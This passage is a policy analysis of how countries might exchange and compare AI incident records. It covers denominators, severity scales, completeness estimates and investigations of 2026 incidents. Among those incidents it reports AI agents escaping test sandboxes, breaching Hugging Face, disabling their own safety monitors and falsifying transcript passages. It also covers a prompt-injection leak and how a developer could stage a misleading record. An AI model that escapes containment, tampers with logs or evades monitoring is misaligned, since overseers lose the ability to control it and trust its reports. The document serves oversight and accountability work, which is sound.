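The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a coalition of companies, academics and non-profit groups, deals with part of this problem by recording incidents separately from the reports about them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, an average of between four and five reports each. In one incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One report's headline mentions 54 workers treated and another's mentions 24 sent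 to hospital, so a careless reader might have counted two accidents. The database also has a category for variants, which are events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes, harms and type of system. Human editors decide which incident each new report belongs to, and they may not always agree.

An exchange could avoid most of the confusion by collecting three numbers: how many flaws there were, how many organisations they affected, and how many of those organisations suffered harm. In the hospital example, the numbers are 1, 40 and 3. Countries could then compare their counts of flaws and their counts of harm separately.

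Two further rules would help. A failure that returns after the developer has declared it fixed should count as a new event, because otherwise a developer could leave a flaw in place all year and record only one event. If several countries report the same flaw, the exchange should give it one shared reference number. Without that, a single flaw in a popular model could appear in 20 national records as 20 unrelated events.

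### Which denominator suits AI

A country whose developers serve half the world will probably have more incidents than one with a single small company. To allow for this, an official has to divide each country's count by some measure of activity, but no single measure suits every kind of event.

| Denominator | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm to members of the public | One user asks a question a month, while another runs agents all day |
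| Queries | Wrong or harmful answers | One query takes a second, while another starts hours of work |
| Agent-hours | Agents that exceed their permissions | A faster model does more in an hour, and idle agents inflate the total |
| Test runs | Escapes from test environments | Many tests give the model no opportunity to escape |
| Training runs | Dangerous behaviour during training | There are few of them, and they vary enormously in size |

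The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, Country C has 12 cases of agents entering systems without permission, 100 million users and 10 million agent-hours. Country D has six cases, 20 million users and 20 million agent-hours. D has two and a half times as many cases per user as C, but only a quarter as many per agent-hour. Agent-hours are the better denominator here because people who only chat with a model give it no chance to enter other systems.

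Even aviation has not settled on one measure. Travel Agent Central's *How Flying Measures Up Against Everyday Risks* describes a report on American airlines that calculates risk per passenger mile, per trip, per hour, per year and per lifetime. What goes on top of the fraction matters as well. Barnett (2015) points out that a crash that kills 28 of 28 passengers and one that kills 28 of 280 look identical in a count of deaths, although the second was far more survivable. He prefers the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed:

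death risk per flight = sum of the shares of passengers killed on each flight ÷ number of flights

Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, used a measure of death risk that weights each crash by the share of passengers killed. A crash that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to the sum, and one that kills a tenth of the passengers adds 0.1. They estimated that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. An exchange of AI incident records could weight its events similarly, for example by the share of a hospital's patient records that an agent deleted.

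Public counts of AI incidents rarely come with a denominator, such as the number of tests run. Anthropic's July review is a partial exception. It found breaches of three organisations in more than 140,000 evaluations, or roughly one for every 47,000. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control during testing, but without the number of tests, its rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's. The two companies may also have defined an incident differently.

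Only the developers have most of these figures, and they have reasons to keep them private. The number of agent-hours shows competitors how well a product is selling, and the number of large training runs shows how fast a company is moving. Even if a developer gave its government the exact figure in confidence and the government passed on only the rate, anyone could work out the figure from the number of events. For example, 12 events at a rate of 1.2 per million agent-hours means there were 10 million agent-hours. The exchange would do better to publish a broad range, such as 5 to 20 million. This would be enough to show that one country has ten times the activity of another, and officials shouldn't rely on finer differences.

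### Categories and severity scales

Totals also depend on how countries classify their events. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some schemes sort AI incidents by cause and others by harm, and reasonable people can put the same incident in different categories. The AI Incident Database offers several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. If one country files the hospital deletions under "software fault" and another files them under "harm to patients", a search for either term will find only one country's events.

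Using several schemes side by side does no harm if every country uses the same ones. Deciding how often to revise a scheme is harder. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that constant revision would make it impossible to compare one year with the next.

Severity ratings depend on who gives them. In the English hospitals, the person who filed a report also rated the harm, and 70.3% of reports described no harm. Doctors were about three times as likely as other staff to report a death. Reports from pharmacies were about three times as likely as others to describe an event without harm, either because pharmacists check prescriptions so closely or because more near misses happen there. AI reports could easily differ in a similar way. If one country's reports come mainly from developers' safety teams and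 another's from customer complaints, the first country's events will seem milder even if its models are no safer.

INES, the common severity scale for nuclear events, runs from level 1, for anomalies, to level 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. An event that harmed nobody can still get a rating if it weakened the plant's layers of protection. AI near misses need a similar scale, and an exchange could rate them by how many safeguards were left when the event stopped.

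But a common scale does not make totals comparable if countries set different minimum levels for reporting. The United States decided in 2001 to send on only events at level 2 or above. Suppose another country has 40 events at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. It would send 45 reports if it shared everything and five under the American rule. Comparing it with the United States would mean ignoring everything below level 2, and even then engineers in the two countries might disagree about which borderline events reach that level. An AI exchange should therefore publish separate totals for each level and compare countries only at levels that all of them report.

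### What public databases count

An official who distrusts governments' own figures may turn to public collections of AI incidents, which depend heavily on journalists rather than on what governments choose to share.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers press reports and sorts them automatically. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It adds that press coverage and changes in how the monitor collects reports can affect these totals, so the growth does not show that incidents became more common at the same pace. Newspapers wrote much more about AI over those years, which alone would have raised the totals.

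The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, which its editors approve. Most of the material comes from the press, academic papers and official investigations. The database also has a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports. A few enthusiasts in one country could therefore raise that country's total considerably.

Relying on press reports to collect AI incidents distorts comparisons between countries most. A failure enters such a collection only if somebody tells a journalist, the journalist can safely publish the story, and the collection covers the language in which it appears. Suppose two countries each have 100 harmful events. In the first, the press reports 30 of them and the collection includes 27. In the second, officials discourage bad news, so the press reports 10, and the collection includes only 4 because it searches few outlets in the local language.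 The first country would appear nearly seven times as dangerous as the second.

Public collections cover near misses even less well than incidents, because journalists have nothing to report when a command is blocked. These collections can still help find events that a government's record should contain, but they are almost useless for ranking countries.

### How one assessment graded 24 countries

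The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed whether 24 countries have the means to report AI incidents, rather than counting the incidents. It wrote the assessment with Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Other universities, research groups and companies contributed, including AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The assessment uses public information up to 31 August 2026. One of its 22 indicators covers incident reporting and near-miss sharing, and each country gets the highest grade for which it qualifies.

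| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Everything required for A, formal arrangements for sharing reports, and either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents listed in public databases |
| A | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and published official records of specific incidents since 2024 |
| B | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement; or both published records and official responses |
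| C | Published records or official responses |
| D | None of these |

Only six of the 24 countries earned an S or an A, compared with 16 for setting technical standards and 16 for monitoring risks. Seven earned one of those grades on a related indicator, which covers sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

These grades separate having a reporting law from publishing records. A country that passes a law but publishes nothing about any incident can't get a grade above B. The distinction matters in California, where developers must already report incidents, but the reports are confidential and the first summary is not due until 2027. A foreign reader can confirm that the duty exists but can't tell whether anyone has complied with it.

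The lower grades are in an odd order for judging safety culture. A country with a reporting law and no published records gets a B, while one that publishes detailed accounts of how its authorities handled incidents may get only a C if it has no law, official channel or sharing arrangement. Yet the country with the C would give a foreign official far more to read. A country can also earn an S without covering near misses if its authorities responded to incidents listed in public databases, which brings back the bias towards events that the press noticed.

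The grades for France, Germany and Italy are not fully independent, because the assessment counts EU law for each country, so one European reporting duty helps all three. The assessment can also count state laws, so California's could improve the grade of the whole United States. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a country with good arrangements would do badly if its websites described them poorly.

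The World Internet Conference does not combine its grades into a score and says they are not a ranking. The grades are most useful to an official planning an exchange, because they set out what to ask a potential partner. They cannot show whether the partner's developers noticed their failures.

### Comparisons that hold up

Aviation shows that some comparisons between countries are reasonable. MIT News describes a later study in which Barnett grouped countries by the risk of death on their airlines. Between 2008 and 2017, the safest group had one death for every 33.1 million passenger boardings. This group was made up of the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. The comparison works because deaths in airliners are hard to hide and airlines carry so many people. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, airlines made about 150 million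 scheduled passenger flights worldwide from 2008 to 2012.

China's place in that group shows that a low death rate does not necessarily mean openness about accidents. An official who judged Chinese airlines by the missing report on the 2022 crash would have expected a much worse safety record. An exchange of AI incident records is likewise more likely to reveal how open a country is than how safe its systems are.

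AI has no comparable measure yet. Deaths and other severe harms are few, and it is often hard to establish whether an AI system caused them. Officials could add up severe harms over five or ten years, but by then developers would have replaced their models many times.

A country's own trend is a better place to start than a comparison between countries, provided the definition, threshold, counting unit and list of reporting companies stay the same. If the country has to change its definition, it should count under both the old and new definitions for a year. If it finds 50 events under the old definition and 80 under the new one, readers will know that a count of 84 the next year is a small rise from 80 rather than a large one from 50.

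In the early years of any incident record, changes mostly reflect people learning to report. English acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, but they had not become that much more dangerous. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that reporting rose steadily after a hospital joined the system. An official should probably ignore changes in an AI record until its main developers have been reporting for several years, and after that should ask about any new monitoring tools.

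Even a mature trend can mislead. Barnett found that accidents and incidents per 100,000 American domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death per flight fell by two thirds. An official who saw only the first figure would have concluded that flying was getting more dangerous. Severe events and near misses are therefore worth tracking separately. If near misses rise while severe events fall over several years, better detection is a plausible explanation. If both rise faster than activity, the developers probably have a real problem.

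Officials can also compare how different countries handled the same flaw. If a faulty update to an AI agent reaches hospitals in five countries on the same day, all five face the same hazard, so differences in their reports are more likely to reflect differences in detection and response. Hospitals in one country might notice the flaw in two days, while those in another take two months. Officials would have to allow for how heavily each country used the agent, since a hospital that runs it once a week has fewer chances to notice the flaw. But they would not need to know how many other events either country had.

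The contents of reports can be compared with more confidence than their number. Two countries might each publish how many of their reported events the developer's own staff found, and how long the typical event went unnoticed. In Hutchinson and colleagues' study, hospitals that reported more had a smaller proportion of slips, trips and falls, which suggests that their staff were reporting a wider range of problems. An AI record that contains only customer complaints would be narrow, like a hospital record that consists mostly of falls. These measures need no denominator, but they cover only the events that somebody detected and shared, so a country that never discovers its slowest failures will seem to detect failures faster than it does.

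## Checking that a record is complete and that lessons were applied

A country's record leaves out the events that its developers never noticed and those that somebody chose not to share. An official abroad can estimate how many are missing, at least among failures that reached other people's computers, because the victims also have evidence.

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence in this way in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in at Hugging Face, and that its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. A government could compare a foreign record with what its own hospitals, companies and ministries have noticed. It would have many places to ask.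 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Estimating what is missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An official can estimate the number of incidents in a country the same way. The country's record is the first catch, and the second is a list from outside sources such as victims, journalists and security firms.

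Suppose the record lists 40 events that outsiders could have noticed. Outside sources know of 25 events, and 10 of these also appear in the record. The record therefore includes 40% of the events on the outside list. If it includes the same share of all such events, the total is 100:

estimated total = events in the record × events known outside ÷ events in both = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists together name only 55 different events, so the estimate implies another 45 that appear in neither.

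The 40% figure probably makes the country's record look more complete than it is. The calculation assumes that events known outside the country are no more likely than others to be in the record. But if an agent takes a public website offline, journalists will hear of it and the developer will find it hard to leave out of the record. If an agent quietly copies a few files, the incident may appear neither in the record nor on the list of events known outside.

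Suppose there were really 250 events, 50 conspicuous and 200 obscure. The record includes 24 conspicuous events and 16 obscure ones, while outside sources know of 20 conspicuous events and five obscure ones. If the two lists overlap only by chance within each group, they should share about 9.6 conspicuous events and 0.4 obscure ones, or 10 in all. The official sees the same three numbers as before and again estimates a total of 100, but the record holds only 16% of the 250 events.

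The sample of 25 is also small, so even if the assumption held, the record's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Redaction can cause an error in the other direction, because if the sender has removed dates and victims' names, the official may not recognise that two entries describe the same event. If three matches were missed, making the true number 13 instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to 77.

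The most useful result of the comparison may therefore be the list of 15 events known to outsiders but missing from the record. The official can ask about each one, and the sending government has to say whether the developer missed it, decided it did not qualify, or withheld it.

This method cannot find near misses that never left a developer's own systems. If a country omitted every such event from its record, the official would still get an estimate of 100.

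### Looking inside the developer

Employees are the most obvious second source for internal events. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who manage critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover reports to foreign governments, and an agent's blocked command at one hospital would probably not count as a substantial danger.

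An exchange could instead ask each government how many staff reports it received and how many described events missing from the record. If employees reported 12 near misses and the record included three of them, it would seem to hold a quarter of all near misses. The true share is probably higher, because employees are most likely to approach the authorities when their company has ignored or hidden something. An anonymous survey would also reach people who have no complaint, and its questions about incidents could come from the English hospital survey.

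Outside investigators can check completeness more directly if the company lets them read its logs. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research first received about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board where the agents communicated and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The team concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small parts missing.

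Investigators can also compile their own list of incidents. In May METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information. If the United States joined an exchange, a foreign official could ask how many of the 44 incidents were in the US record.

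A government could estimate the reporting rate, even for near misses that no outsider could see, by planting events. With the consent of a developer's senior managers, a tester could stage ten harmless escape attempts over a year without warning the monitoring staff. If six appeared in the record with the right dates, the reporting rate would be about 60%. This estimate would be rough because staff may recognise a planted event and real agents find routes that no tester has thought of.

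### A frank account with the wrong cause

A complete record can still explain events wrongly. In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. Many had expected evasion, and the detail impressed them. The IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, relied on the Soviet account in its first report, INSAG-1, which mostly blamed operators for breaking the rules during a test.

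In 1992 the group published a revised report, INSAG-7, which placed much of the blame on the reactor's design instead. In some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl. INSAG also found that some of the actions it had called violations had broken no rule in force, although it still thought the operators had shown poor judgement.

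A foreign official who judged Soviet nuclear safety by how candid the Soviet delegation was in Vienna would have overrated it. She might also have concluded that other reactors of the same type were safe as long as their operators followed the rules.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to much more than operator error, including impossible tasks in the test. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI also admits that training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

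But OpenAI and its outside investigators, METR and Redwood, disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online, while METR and Redwood do not think that was their main aim. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. The disagreement affects which fix to choose. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, hiding the solutions would do little to stop them, and removing the impossible tasks would probably do more.

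The two reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The statements may refer to different logs, but someone who had read only OpenAI's report would not know there was an apparent discrepancy to check.

### What an investigation needs

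*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into how the developer built the system, the circumstances the agent worked in, and errors in how it handled the task. All three could apply to the hospital agent that tried to delete patient records, and each would need a different fix. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks over caution, somebody had given it access to the records, and it may have misread an instruction about which files to tidy.

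Investigators need logs of what the agent read, reasoned and did to tell these causes apart, along with documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools the agent could use. After a serious incident, they may also need to rerun the same version of the model. Public databases contain almost none of this information. Ezell and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email make it leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not tell from the public notices why the model had followed the instructions or whether the fix was adequate.

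The logs also have to be kept until someone asks for them. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The earliest of Anthropic's 2026 breaches went unnoticed for about three months. That breach happened in a test, and the company still had the transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same, the logs could have been deleted before anyone looked.

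METR set out its requirements for a full investigation on 28 July, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI. It got only part of what it had asked for.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What METR and Redwood had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model that did most of the hacking |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the message board |
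| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| A judgement on the planned repairs | None; also out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanation by recreating the behaviour in that model.

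The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. METR and Redwood therefore saw very little from the weeks when OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs and let the tests continue. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope.

The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but says it cannot rule them out.

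Investigators who depend on a company's invitation can be influenced by it in what they write. METR's staff acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in air accidents, or the law to require this after sufficiently severe incidents.

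Some outside reviews are much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. An official who hears that METR has reviewed a developer should therefore ask what METR had access to.

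### Signs that a developer learned

Even a developer that has found the right cause may not act on it. An official can look for several signs that it did:

- the time from the event to its detection, and from detection to repair;
- a cause that goes beyond one person's mistake;
- a test of the repair, preferably by somebody who was trying to defeat it;
- changes at other developers with the same weakness;
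- no return of the same failure, despite continued monitoring.

None of these is reliable alone, as OpenAI's repair in early July shows. By then the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 May agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the test environments, and an internal team noticed at about the same time. On 27 June staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the right test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

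On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They had a rebuilt version online within six hours, told Artifactory's maker about the flaw the next day, and restarted the tests on 7 July. If OpenAI had sent a report to an exchange that day, the repair would have looked excellent. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and the July attack followed.

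The report would also have needed more than one detection date. Someone at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May, but the company did not recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. An exchange should therefore collect separate dates for when someone first noticed a problem, when someone with authority understood it, and when the activity stopped.

The table applies three of the signs to the main incidents of 2026.

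| | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, three breaches | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from event to detection | Nine days from the first intrusion | About three months for the earliest | About 15 minutes |
| Response after detection | Tests stopped within about a day | Changes announced 39 days after its review began | Training run stopped after two hours or more |
| Causes the company named | Impossible tasks, training rewards, weak isolation | A misconfigured test environment; training tasks that encourage misbehaviour | A configuration error |
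| Test of the repair | None described before tests restarted in early July | New tests of models before release | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents before training resumed |

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic seems to have learned from another company's incident, which is the purpose of routinely exchanging incident records. It began reviewing its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a critical letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

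Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. Correcting the configuration would not be enough to close the case, because tighter containment would not have dealt with the behaviour in another incident the post mentions. In that incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took actions that nobody had authorised.

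ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists planned changes to containment, monitoring, rules for outside testers and the models themselves, and says 150 product engineers would move to work mainly on security. The number of engineers is evidence of effort but little evidence of results. Better evidence could come from a new test, in which Anthropic gives its models a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution before release and checks what they do. If it published the results for each new model, outsiders could see whether its models were trying forbidden solutions less often.

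Anthropic also said it planned an independent review of the incidents with METR. That review is separate from METR's November report on how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, within weeks of OpenAI's repairs, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI paused training again, and the upgrades it had made since July had proved insufficient.

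In its August report, OpenAI had set goals that outsiders can compare with what happened. One was to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape in about 15 minutes, so OpenAI met this goal. Staff were also supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI missed this second goal by a wide margin, because an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours (two, according to California's complaint).

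The agent in September used a different flaw from the one in July, so a developer could record the escape as a new problem. But the underlying weakness was similar, because both escapes went through a supporting service. In July it was the service that supplied software packages, and in September it was one that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that could provide a way around its defences, so the September escape would probably count as a recurring event under the nuclear agencies' definition.

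OpenAI tested its next repair before restarting training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to break out of virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October. A test that finds real flaws is more convincing than one that finds none, but OpenAI was still checking its own work.

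In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

In the September tests, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time. A report that they had "fixed" the fault in February would have been accurate, but people running the released version remained vulnerable. Officials should therefore ask whether a repair has reached the people who need it.

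### Failed learning or better detection

A second recorded escape may mean that a developer learned nothing from the first, or that it now notices escapes it used to miss. Suppose a company's agents make 20 escape attempts in one quarter and its monitors catch two. After repairs, the agents make eight attempts in the next quarter and the monitors catch six. The number of recorded attempts triples, although the actual number has fallen by 60%.

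The developer could separate the two explanations by running its new monitors over its old logs. If the monitors find 15 of the 20 earlier attempts, readers can compare 15 with six and see an improvement. OpenAI has used its latest techniques to re-examine millions of past runs, so it could probably publish such a comparison.

Both explanations are partly right for the September escape. OpenAI noticed it far sooner than the July attack, but better detection does not explain how the agent got out or why the shutdown failed. The monitoring had also underrated the seriousness of some earlier attempts of this kind, and one monitoring system did not cover that training environment, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed further cases of agents disabling or weakening their monitors and said it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI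 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

An official could therefore reasonably have more confidence in OpenAI's detection after September than after July, but still doubt its containment. She should wait for a longer period without escapes, and for someone outside the company to test the defences, before deciding that the October repair worked.

### How to stage a convincing record

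A developer that knew these signs could produce a record that showed them. It could report only small events that its own staff had found within an hour, blame each on training or management rather than on one engineer, and attach a successful test of the repair. It could also list a recurrence under a new name, or stage a few harmless failures for its monitors to catch.

An invented record would probably look too tidy. Developers find some problems months late, can't explain others and make repairs that later fail. OpenAI's August report includes both the advice not to stop the test in June and the repair that failed within two days. A company inventing a good record would be unlikely to include either. But a cleverer company might add a few failures for realism, so a record's appearance alone is a weak test of whether it is genuine.

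Random checks are harder to prepare for. Suppose an inspector from the developer's own government picks 20 alerts at random from its monitoring logs and asks what happened after each. If one alert in ten led to an event that the developer left out of the record, the inspector has an 88% chance of picking at least one such alert. The developer could delete those alerts beforehand, but it would need engineers to do it, and any of them might tell the authorities.

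A year after each event is closed, the exchange could also ask the people affected whether the problem had come back. A company can easily write one misleading report, but it would have to keep that report consistent with victims' logs, employees' memories and its own later reports. A court or regulator may also obtain internal figures that are higher than the published ones, as California says it did with OpenAI's losses of control.
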